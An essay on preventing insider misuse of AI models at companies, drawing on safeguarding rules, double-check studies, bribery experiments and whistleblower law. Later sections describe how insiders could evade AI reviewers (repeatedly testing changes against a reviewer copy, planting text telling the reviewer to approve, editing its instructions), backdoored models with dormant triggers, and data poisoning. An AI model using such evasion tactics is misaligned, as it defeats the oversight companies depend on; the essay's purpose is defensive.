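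A witness may have no power to stop anything, but can still deter abuse. A second adult with a group of children, like a window in a classroom door, makes an abuser expect to be seen. Both safeguards depend on people being willing to notice and act.

### The two-adult rule in youth organisations

Scouting America, the largest American scouting organisation, requires at least two registered adult leaders at every activity. It also bars leaders from one-to-one contact with young members. Any private conversation between a leader and a child must take place in view of other people.

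The evidence that such rules reduce abuse is indirect. The closest evidence is Leclerc and colleagues' finding that penetrative abuse was less likely when someone who could intervene was nearby, but this correlation doesn't show the effect of a rule requiring a second adult. The Boys & Girls Clubs trial doesn't show whether such rules reduce abuse because it didn't measure abuse.

The rule could plausibly prevent abuse, because most abusers want privacy. But most of the abuse in the 43 barring files happened off the premises, so a second adult in the scout hall would have prevented little of it. The ban on one-to-one contact elsewhere probably matters at least as much. The second adult may also be the abuser's spouse, friend or subordinate. A club can reduce that problem by changing the pairs regularly.

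An AI company could require a witness for the few sessions in which a red-teamer uses a helpful-only model on the most dangerous subjects. The witness would need enough expertise to follow the session, but a specialist from another team would be a better choice than the red-teamer's closest collaborator.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose a reviewer misses 20 per cent of bad requests. If a second reviewer is equally good and judges each request independently, only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both.

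Suppose the second reviewer trusts the first and approves half of the requests he passes without examining them. He misses 20 per cent of bad requests. She approves half of those unexamined and misses a fifth of the rest, so 12 per cent of bad requests get through, three times as many as before. Training her to miss only 10 per cent of the bad requests she examines would lower the figure to 11 per cent. Getting her to examine every request would lower it to 4 per cent, even without the training.

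The risk of collusion depends heavily on who picks the approver. Suppose 2 per cent of staff would knowingly approve a harmful request. If the requester can choose among 20 approvers, the chance that at least one would collude is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰). If the company assigns an approver at random, the chance that this person would collude is 2 per cent.

A requester who can choose his own approver may be reported each time he asks the wrong colleague to collude. But a colleague who approves everything without reading it would also let the request through, and people in an office tend to know who that is.

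A requester can also get around random assignment by withdrawing and resubmitting a request until he draws an approver who will collude. After 20 different approvers, the risk of collusion is back to 33 per cent. A resubmitted request should go to the same approver as before or show its history. Requiring two assigned approvers would cut the risk to 0.04 per cent, but only if the two are unconnected, and a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee may well have recruited another.

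### Nurses who check each other's work

Hospitals have measured how well a second person catches mistakes, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these, in which the second nurse had to check everything without hearing the first nurse's answers.

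The nurses double-checked 94 per cent of those doses, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. In the rest, one nurse gave the other information such as the name of the drug, which primed the second nurse to find what she expected. Double-checking had no measurable benefit. Observers found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others, counting departures from procedure as errors.

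When policy didn't require a double-check, there were 29 errors per 100 doses that nurses chose to double-check, compared with 37 per 100 that they didn't. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for these checks, perhaps because they were unsure of something. But the nurses decided which doses to check, so the doses may have differed in other ways too.

Independent double checks caught more errors than single checks in a randomised trial, although the gain was modest. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in simulated medication rounds with planted errors. Nurses working alone detected 66.3 per cent of the errors, and pairs checking independently detected 77.7 per cent. If the two nurses' lapses had been unrelated, the pairs would have detected about 89 per cent.

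Some errors are presumably hard for anyone to spot, which would explain part of the shortfall. The researchers also found signs of social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when sharing a task. These were clearest among nurses with less than five years' experience, whose detection rate was 26 per cent higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Pairing made no significant difference to this group's results, but it raised detection among experienced nurses from 63.2 to 82.5 per cent.

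Older research supports the same conclusion. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) reported that double-checking improved detection but still missed many errors. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked found planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors on real wards.

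These studies probably overstate how well a reviewer at an AI company would do, because the nurses were looking for honest mistakes, while an insider writes his request to look innocent. Priming and loafing should still carry over, since they come from how people share work and have little to do with medicine. A reviewer who reads "fixes a formatting bug" at the top of a change is primed in the same way as a nurse who has just heard the name of the drug. The company could hide the engineer's explanation until the reviewer has written down what she thinks the change does, and then ask her to compare the two.

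The company could also copy the trial's method by slipping harmless test requests into the queue, including some that a careful reviewer should refuse. It could then replace the 20 per cent miss rate assumed above with a measured one. Reviewers who know that some requests are tests may also read every request more carefully.

In Sydney, each double-check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital and cost roughly A$2.7 million a year. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk is low among the reasons nurses skip checks. An AI company that requires a second signature for everything should expect similar delays and skipped checks, so it would do better to require one only for a short list of dangerous acts and give approvers time to read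 each request.

### Bribes and dice

Two people can also decide to break the rules together. Auditors and anti-corruption bodies often recommend the "four-eyes principle", which requires at least two people to take a decision. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich.

In Schikora's game, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the bribe, or accept it and then choose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell either on other participants or on a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

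Some bribers faced a single official and others faced two who had to agree. If the two still disagreed after a second vote and a minute of online chat, the honest choice stood, so either could veto a corrupt deal. Single officials completed the corrupt deal 25 per cent of the time. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed to it about 6 per cent of the time. Pairs completed it 47 per cent of the time when each received the full bribe, and 42 per cent when they split it.

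The chat messages help to explain this, as arguments about making money dominated them and crowded out concern for others. Pairs also seem to have better understood that a briber who got his favour would pay again in the next round. A lone official who took the money and did nothing counted as a failed deal, so the lower figure for individuals partly reflects dishonest officials who cheated the briber.

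Other experimenters instead required two people to agree on the briber's side. They found no effect in a single round but a reduction in bribes when the game was repeated. The effect of adding a person therefore seems to depend on which side of the transaction that person is on and how long the relationship lasts.

Weisel and Shalvi (*The collaborative roots of corruption*, 2015) used dice to study how shared rewards affect honesty. One person rolled a die in private and reported the number. A partner saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the numbers matched, each earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Honest pairs would have matched in 16.7 per cent of rounds. The actual pairs reported a match in 81.5 per cent, and half of the second players reported one in all 20 rounds. People who worked alone and rolled both dice reported a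 match 55 per cent of the time.

The rate fell to about 42 per cent when the second player received one euro per round whatever happened. This suggests that a reviewer should gain nothing from approving. Debevoise warned that an employee might tamper with a sales model to improve his figures. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the same figures would also gain from letting the change through, but one who works outside the team for fixed pay would not.

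The dice game is one of 21 tasks in *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. People lied more when their partners lied and as a task went on, and less when their lies harmed a third party. Leib suggested in *Scientific American* that managers act on even small deceits and make the harm to others more prominent. For example, an approval form could ask who would suffer if the request were dishonest. A company can also rotate its reviewers so that no pair works together for years and develops bad habits.

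Participants in these experiments could not be punished, and only a few euros were at stake. Employees who misuse a model risk their careers and possibly prison, so the percentages don't show how many of them would collude. The participants also shared the profits, whereas an approver at an AI company gains nothing when a colleague reads his former partner's messages, so she may be an effective check on him. The results are more worrying for misconduct that benefits a whole team, because everyone close enough to the work to understand the request also stands to gain.

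### Two-party control at AI developers

In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* called for "two-party control" over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. Anyone who needed access to a critical system would have to ask a colleague for it and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that large technology companies already worked this way and that even small AI developers could do so.

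The company has since put part of this into practice. Its ASL-3 protections, announced in May 2025, include two-party authorisation for access to model weights. But this doesn't restrain an employee who queries a helpful-only model, and approving every query would be impractical. A second person can instead approve the project, the model version and the subjects it may cover, and a witness can sit in on the most dangerous sessions.

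Retraining needs approval before the work starts, because hidden changes are hard to find afterwards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes models with secret behaviour that stays dormant in normal testing until a particular trigger appears. Looking for statistical oddities in the weights worked less well on large models. Working backwards to find the trigger was more successful but took far more computing. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods infeasible for today's large language models, and completely removing a hidden behaviour remains unsolved.

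Even before training, a reviewer can't read all the data. Suppose an insider has planted 250 corrupted examples among a million. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing any of them, and she might not recognise one if she did. It is more useful for her to approve the source of the data and have the system verify that nobody has altered the data since.

An insider may also split a harmful change into several edits. One edit lets the model read a new file, another saves its answers in an unusual folder, and a third sends that folder to an outside address. Three reviewers could each approve one edit in good faith. Related changes should therefore go to the same reviewer, who also needs to see the engineer's other recent changes.

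Two-person rules need a faster route for emergencies. If a model starts leaking customer data at three in the morning, the engineer on duty shouldn't have to wait for a colleague to wake up and approve her fix. The company can let her act alone, provided the system immediately alerts two other people and her extra access expires within an hour. Someone should then review what she did. If engineers use this route every week, the ordinary approval process is too slow.

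### Unauthorised changes at xAI and ByteDance

Elon Musk's company xAI twice blamed an employee for changing the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users noticed a new instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had thought the change would help, and that Musk was not involved.

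On this account, one person could change what Grok told everyone who used it. xAI let the public read Grok's instructions, so users were able to point out the change, and the company then reversed it. Babuschkin took this as a sign that "the system is working as it should". But outsiders caught the change only after it had taken effect. Either no one else had to approve it beforehand, or the employee was able to ignore that requirement.

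In May 2025, Grok began bringing up South African racial politics and claims of "white genocide" on social media. xAI said an employee had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy (The Star, *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial*, 2025). The company already had a review process for such changes, but admitted that it "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches*, 2025).

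xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, where Newsday found them the same day. It also promised extra checks to ensure that employees couldn't change them without review, and a team on duty around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed, according to VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*.

The extra checks address the failure most directly. A review process that an employee can skip relies on that employee choosing to follow it. The system that runs Grok has to reject any instructions that a second person hasn't approved, and nobody should be able to switch off that requirement alone. Publishing the instructions lets many more people see them, but this helps only if the published copy matches the version in use. The duty team, like the users in February, would act after the harm had begun.

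xAI didn't name either employee, and outsiders have only the company's account of what happened. A company embarrassed by its chatbot has a reason to blame an individual. A record of who proposed and approved each change would make such an explanation easier to test, and would also protect an employee who had merely followed orders.

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model in a research project. The company said that online rumours had exaggerated the scale of the damage and that the episode had not affected its commercial products. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

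The company's brief statement did not explain how an intern could disrupt the project. If he altered shared code, requiring a second person's approval would have been an obvious barrier. If he exploited a software flaw, an approval rule might not have applied, because he could have acted without requesting approval. Two-person rules cover only the routes a company knows about, so it still needs to limit what an intern's account can access.

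### Can an AI system be the second person?

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 2,000 changes a day, and a careful human review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, the full working time of about 42 employees. In practice, reviewers would probably start approving changes without reading them. An AI reviewer could examine every change in full, and it could refuse a senior engineer without being influenced by friendship or fear for its career.

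An engineer with access to a copy of an AI reviewer can test different versions of a harmful change on it until one passes. If each version independently has a 10 per cent chance of approval, he has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one approved in ten attempts. With a human reviewer, he would have to submit all ten versions and explain himself. The company should therefore restrict access to the reviewing model and alert someone to repeated rejections.

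An insider might also hide text in the code change that tells the AI reviewer to approve it, or edit the reviewer's standing instructions, as someone did with Grok's. Any change to the AI reviewer therefore needs approval from a person. If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may miss the same problems both times. A different model, preferably from another developer, is more likely to catch them.

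The share of bad changes that get through depends heavily on how the company combines AI and human review. If each independently misses 20 per cent of bad changes, requiring approval from both lets 4 per cent through. But if people see only what the AI flags, the 20 per cent it misses get through, along with a fifth of the 80 per cent it flags. That makes 36 per cent in total, compared with 20 per cent if people reviewed everything without the AI.

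Filtering saves a great deal of labour, since reading only 5 per cent of the 2,000 changes would take about 17 person-hours a day. It is reasonable for changes that the company can easily reverse. A person should have to approve the most dangerous acts, regardless of what the AI reviewer concludes. These include switching off filters or logging, changing the instructions of a public model, retraining a model that colleagues rely on and moving model weights. Few of these acts are urgent, so the company can delay them if requests arrive faster than people can read them.

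## Reporting concerns about colleagues

An insider who asks a colleague to run a few requests on an AI tool for him gives her reason to wonder what he is doing. Two-person rules create such moments deliberately, but people notice most things about their colleagues by chance, in a conversation or on a screen across the room. These observations help prevent misuse only if someone reports them to a person who can act.

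### From unease to public disclosure

Suppose an engineer sees a colleague ask the company's AI assistant where a woman on another team will be that evening. He may have a good reason, but the engineer can still tell a designated person that it made her uneasy. This is called raising a low-level concern, and she doesn't have to believe that he did anything wrong to do it. If she saw him reading the woman's private messages, she can make an allegation, a claim that a particular person did a particular harmful thing. The company then has to investigate.

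She could also report her concern outside the company. An outside authority, such as the police or a regulator, may be able to compel the company to answer and can usually keep its secrets. If she instead goes public, through a journalist or on social media, she cannot take the disclosure back, and anyone can see it, including the colleague and people who could exploit a weakness she describes.

A company can reasonably expect more evidence and care from an employee reporting a concern the further she spreads the information. It misapplies this standard if it demands proof before it will listen to a low-level concern, or if it treats a report to a regulator as a leak to the press.

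### Why colleagues stay silent

In most of the 43 barring files, someone had worried about the adult beforehand, and many of those people told no one in authority. Munro and Fish (2015) tried to explain such silence in *Hear no evil, see no evil*, written for Australia's Royal Commission. They used ideas from aviation and health care, where investigators who find that a person made a mistake go on to ask what made it likely.

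Munro and Fish had only two case studies. One concerned Steven Larkins, a scout leader whose colleagues suspected him and told senior people, who responded ineffectively. The other concerned Jonathan Lord, who worked for the YMCA's after-school service in New South Wales. His colleagues saw how he behaved with children but did not recognise it as grooming. Munro and Fish relied on hearings that had not covered everything they wanted to know, and they call their findings speculative. The findings are better read as a list of plausible causes than as a measure of how common each one is.

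One cause is that the signs are ambiguous. Larkins handed out sweets at a swimming pool and encouraged children to join the Scouts. Someone reported this as suspicious, but it could also have been a clumsy way of recruiting. Good teachers form special relationships with pupils too, so a rule against "inappropriate" closeness still leaves staff to judge which relationships are inappropriate.

People also judge such signs by what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Lord told a co-worker early on that he had a soft spot for children. She took this as commitment to his career, and later explained away his extra attention to them in the same way. Other staff each saw an incident or two and thought he was just a nice man. Knowing about this bias doesn't help much, because people who re-examine their own opinions tend to think first of the evidence that supports them.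 Munro and Fish found more promise in having someone else argue the opposite case.

Hindsight, by contrast, makes the warning signs seem clearer than they were. A list of Lord's behaviour looks damning now, but his colleagues saw each incident in the middle of a busy day, alongside plenty of evidence that he was good at his job.

Staying silent often seemed sensible at the time. Many YMCA staff broke the rules on babysitting and on letting children sit on their laps, so Lord didn't stand out when he did the same. In the Scouts, one senior volunteer believed that he couldn't suspend a leader without proof under the procedures. A manager told a youth worker not to report a worrying text message because the information was third-hand. Munro and Fish call this "local rationality", meaning that people do what looks reasonable from their position.

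Some people keep quiet because they fear harming an innocent colleague or themselves. An unfounded suspicion can ruin a reputation, and studies of whistleblowing describe reprisals that include demotion, ostracism and dismissal. At the YMCA where Lord worked, staff could write down concerns in a "communication book", but one worker did not record her concerns about him there because he could have read them. Another said that things always seemed to get back to people. Few staff knew that the YMCA had a separate whistleblowing service.

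Staff also become less vigilant over time. Most people who work with children will never knowingly meet an abuser among their colleagues, so they come to feel that there is nothing to worry about. If managers ask staff to report every small concern, staff may hear so many false alarms that they become cynical. Cutting a corner seems safe when nothing bad follows, and it eventually becomes normal practice. Insider misuse of AI is probably rare at any one company too, and a research team may go years without a real case.

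Munro and Fish suggest that people with concerns should be able to discuss them with an adviser outside the organisation. Small organisations can't employ a specialist, and friendship with the person suspected may influence an internal one. Occasionally the specialist is the abuser. In England, a court convicted a senior paediatrician at Stoke Mandeville Hospital of sexual abuse committed while Jimmy Savile, a television presenter, was abusing patients there.

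### Culture and the cost of failure

Advice lines and written procedures may work in one organisation and fail in another. Donald Palmer and Valerie Feldman (2017), in *Toward a more comprehensive analysis of the role of organizational culture in child sexual abuse in institutional contexts*, trace this partly to culture, meaning shared assumptions, values, beliefs and norms. They argue that culture can affect whether abuse happens, whether anyone detects it and how the organisation responds. They built the framework from sociology and management theory and illustrated it with selected cases, many from the Royal Commission, so they did not test how much difference culture makes. The framework is still a useful reminder that what staff have learned about loyalty affects whether they use a hotline. Many engineers won't call one if they believe that the worst thing a colleague can do is embarrass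 the company.

Munro and Fish cite aviation and nuclear power as models because the best organisations in those industries expect mistakes and encourage people to admit them. Jonathan West objected in an October 2015 reply published by Mandate Now, a British group that campaigns for mandatory reporting. He argued that these industries became reliable because a plane crash is almost impossible to hide and very costly to the airline. An institution that can conceal abuse has much less reason to pay for prevention, and may even have an interest in not finding out. West thought these incentives could have contributed to the Scouts' response to Larkins as much as any error of reasoning.

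West's objection applies strongly to AI companies, because hidden misuse does them little harm unless someone inside speaks. He wanted the law to support staff who report on reasonable grounds, and to penalise people or leaders who fail to. But incentives don't make ambiguous signs easier to interpret, and leaders who fear punishment may get better at hiding problems. His own example also shows that the prospect of a damaging failure doesn't always make an organisation act on warnings. NASA kept flying the space shuttle after seals had eroded on earlier flights, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, even though the agency could not have hidden such an accident.

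### Keeping a record of small concerns

Munro and Fish also disagree with West about how much to report. They warn that a low threshold for reporting brings in many harmless cases and can damage innocent people, while a high one misses early signs of abuse. West replies that small concerns are what allow an organisation to act before anyone is harmed. Several reports about one person can reveal a pattern, and a quiet warning may deter someone by showing them that others have noticed.

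He cites government research from 2010 that classed 2 per cent of referrals to England's designated officers as malicious. This suggests that malicious referrals are rare, but it gives little information about honest mistakes, which were Munro and Fish's main worry.

England's statutory guidance for schools, *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, defines a low-level concern broadly enough to include a "nagging doubt" that an adult has breached the staff code of conduct. Schools should record each concern, its context and their response, and review the records for patterns. They should generally leave low-level concerns out of references unless the conduct later meets the threshold for an allegation. The guidance also encourages staff to report themselves if they have been in a situation that others could misread.

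The record matters because several concerns about the same person are much stronger evidence than one. In the earlier example, three of the company's 3,000 staff would misuse their access. Suppose colleagues raise a concern about a typical innocent employee once in 20 years on average, and about each of the three misusers once a year. Over three years, about 417 innocent people will have at least one concern on record, so a single concern is very weak evidence. But only one or two innocent people will have three or more, as will one or two of the misusers, so a person with that many concerns is about as likely as not to be a misuser.

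If the company deletes each concern after a year, a misuser has only an 8 per cent chance of having three on file at the end of any given year. Changing managers every year has the same effect if nobody passes on the notes.

The calculation assumes that the concerns are independent. If three friends discuss a colleague over lunch and then each report him, their reports amount to one concern. An unpopular person, or one with an unfamiliar accent, may attract more reports than his conduct deserves. Whoever reviews the record should therefore look at what people saw as well as counting the reports.

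### Officers outside the employer

An employer that investigates its own staff may be tempted to find no wrongdoing. In England, every local authority has a designated officer for allegations against people who work with children, and employers are expected to contact the officer within one working day. The officer advises the employer, brings in the police or social services where necessary and follows the case to its end. The employer still decides whether to discipline the person, but can't easily drop the case.

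Several Australian states go further with reportable-conduct schemes, which began in New South Wales in 1999. When Victoria introduced its version in 2017, it required the head of an organisation to notify an independent state body within three business days of learning of an allegation, investigate the allegation and report the findings. The state body could then check whether the organisation had investigated properly. It could also connect allegations from different employers, which a single employer can't do.

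Such schemes depend on the outside body telling the right person. A screening authority assessed Larkins as a medium risk and, following its procedure, sent the result to his employer. Larkins was the head of that agency, and he put a falsified version on file. Reports about a security chief's conduct must not go to that chief.

Mandatory reporting laws require people such as teachers and doctors to tell the authorities when they suspect abuse. In *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (2016), Ben Mathews and two co-authors compared the three years before Western Australia introduced a duty to report sexual abuse in 2009 with the four years after. The average number of reports a year from the professions covered rose from 662 to 2,448, and the number that investigators substantiated rose from 160 to 327.

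The duty to report seems to have helped the authorities identify about twice as many abused children. But the share of reports that were substantiated fell from about 24 per cent to 13 per cent, and there were nearly 11 additional reports for each additional substantiated case. The study had no comparison state, so growing public awareness may explain part of the increase. Most of the reports were not about colleagues, whom people may be slower to accuse.

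All Australian states and territories have mandatory reporting laws, though they differ on who must report and what. England had no general duty to report when West wrote. The Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse recommended one in 2022, and the UK government included one for England in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. That version made it a crime to stop someone from reporting, but left employers, professional regulators and the barring service to deal with failures to report.

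A similar duty at AI companies would suit serious allegations, such as an attempt to get a model's help with a weapon, but not low-level concerns, since a regulator could do little with thousands of reports about borrowed logins. AI companies also lack an obvious equivalent of the designated officer. Several companies could jointly pay for an outside adviser with the technical knowledge to understand a worrying session and a duty to keep it confidential.

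### What a low-level concern about model use looks like

In a school, the code of conduct tells staff what counts as a departure from normal behaviour. AI companies need something similar for their models, because an engineer can't tell whether a colleague's request is odd if nobody has said what the model is for. The following would be worth recording even though each probably has an innocent explanation:

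- An engineer asks a colleague to run a request from her account because his own access has expired.
- A red-teamer's questions keep returning to a subject outside her assignment.
- Someone jokes about looking up a former girlfriend with the company's AI assistant.
- A researcher turns off logging for a quick test and forgets, more than once, to turn it back on.

All four describe something a person did with the company's systems. A colleague's nationality, politics, low mood or criticism of management does not belong in the record. If employees can report one another for disagreeing with the company, a system meant to catch misuse will soon collect reports of dissent.

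Concerns should go to a small team outside the research groups and their line management, with a second recipient for concerns about the team itself. A manager who hears a concern informally should pass it on the same day, so that it isn't lost if the manager leaves. Contractors' staff need the same route. Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were using its models beyond their assigned work, and co-workers might have raised this earlier if they'd had somebody to tell.

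AI makes the problem of the communication book worse. An assistant that can search all the company's files may find the file of concerns and summarise it for the person it describes. That person could just ask the assistant, without having to search a database for their own name as Robert Hanssen did at the FBI. The company should keep the file on a system that neither the assistant nor ordinary administrators can open, and record everyone who reads it.

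### Treating the person named fairly

For most low-level concerns, a conversation is enough. Someone from the team tells the engineer what his colleague saw, without naming her, and asks what he was doing. If he was arranging a surprise party, the record should include that explanation. If he had misunderstood a rule, he learns the correct one from the conversation. In a small team he may guess who reported him, so the company should promise to protect her from reprisals as well as hide her name.

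When an allegation is serious, investigators should preserve the logs and pause the suspect's access to the systems concerned before they tell him about it and hear his side. Otherwise he can delete files or agree on a story with a friend. A pause on full pay, described to his team as routine, does less damage than a public suspension. Investigators should tell him what he is accused of in enough detail for him to answer it, and somebody who took no part in the investigation should make the decision.

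The company should also keep concerns out of promotion decisions and delete them after a fixed period that is long enough for a pattern to appear. It should discipline people who make deliberately false reports, but not people who make mistaken ones. If it punishes an engineer because her suspicion was wrong, her colleagues will wait for proof before reporting, as the Scouts did.

### The OpenAI dismissals

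An AI company has real secrets to protect, including from insiders working for foreign states. But the rules that stop an employee from leaking a model's design can also stop her from warning outsiders that the model is dangerous. At the end of September 2026 or very soon after, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. They and the company still disagree about whether this was a case of leaking secrets or of warning about danger.

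Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

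OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. According to the company, each had done so more than once, and the violations went beyond their work with outside evaluators (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

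The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had been given that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but that they never did.

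OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this from a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

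The public evidence isn't enough to settle the dispute. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people use them for privacy, and they also erase any evidence that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI also already knew Redwood, having let it and METR examine internal records of the break-in. Wang's explanation accounts for why she still had access to the inbox, but neither side has said publicly what she opened or why, so we can't tell whether she misused it. Least privilege would have avoided the question by ending her access when the recruiting work ended.

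The dismissals can discourage warnings even if OpenAI was right about all three. In a letter to the company's safety leadership, the researchers wrote that terminations "executed and communicated so abruptly" were chilling its open culture. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing the same, so their safest choice is to say nothing to outsiders. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons not to publish details, but it could have given each researcher a written explanation and let someone independent review it.

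Staff have had reason to doubt that internal warnings work. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two employees told executives months before the break-in that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, including what the three shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

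Earlier disputes at OpenAI followed a similar course. In 2024 the company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, officially for sharing a document with outside researchers. He said the company had told him he was dismissed rather than warned because of a security memo. The blog post *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, which is sympathetic to him, relies on his account. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that almost no one can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Employers also have difficulty disproving it.

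### Whistleblower law in California and Europe

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

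California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what she reports, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This eases the difficulty of proof that Sayidali and colleagues describe.

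The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors every quarter. An officer accused in the report does not get that briefing.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. It does not extend to reports made to outside safety groups such as METR and Redwood. "Catastrophic" means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An engineer who reports a colleague for reading a former partner's messages would have to rely on broader laws that protect reports of crime.

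In November 2025 the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the EU, opened a secure channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously and still exchange messages with the office. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, applies to breaches of the act from August 2026. It protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report led to no proper action or the danger is imminent. The act mainly regulates companies, however, so misuse by one employee will often fall outside it.

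### What companies promise their staff

OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" when the open letter appeared, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It published a policy on raising concerns later that year. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it, and to protect them from retaliation. Reports about that executive would go to the board. Anthropic also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

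These promises mainly cover wrongdoing by the company. An employee worried about a teammate's use of a model could probably use the same channels but might not think of them, much as few YMCA workers knew about theirs. To find out whether staff would use the channels, companies can ask them in an anonymous survey whom they would tell. They can also publish how many concerns they receive and how long they take to respond. If a company of several thousand people receives few or no concerns, it is more likely that staff don't trust the channel than that nobody has noticed anything.

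A company can also reduce the conflict between keeping secrets and letting staff raise concerns by setting rules before a dispute begins. It can name the regulators and evaluators whom staff may contact without permission, and list the few things staff must not disclose, such as model weights and working exploits. Researchers assigned to an outside audit need those limits in writing, along with a channel that keeps a record both sides can consult later. If the company wants to dismiss someone who has recently raised a concern or worked with an auditor, a person outside management should review the evidence first. The review would delay the dismissal of a real leaker by a few days, but it would give colleagues better grounds to believe the stated reason.

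## Logs, monitoring and audit

Colleagues can report only what they notice, and much of what an employee does with an AI model is out of their sight. A company can use its own records to catch some of what colleagues miss. Logging means recording who did what on a system, and when. Live monitoring means examining that activity as it happens, so that a person or a program can step in. An audit is an independent check, after the event, of whether people followed the rules.

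Suppose an engineer asks a helpful-only model how to break into a former partner's email. A log lets investigators reconstruct the session later, but it doesn't stop him and may go unread for years. Live monitoring can interrupt him if it recognises the request in time, for example by pausing the session until a security officer has looked at it. An audit comes too late to stop that session but may expose him before he does it again. Any of the three can deter him if he expects someone to look and expects to face consequences for what they find.

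Live monitoring and audit both depend on the quality of the log. For an AI model, the log needs the full text of each request and answer, the model version and whether its filters were on. It should also list the files and tools the model opened on the user's behalf. An AI agent may take thousands of steps after a single instruction, so the log has to link each step to the person who gave the instruction.

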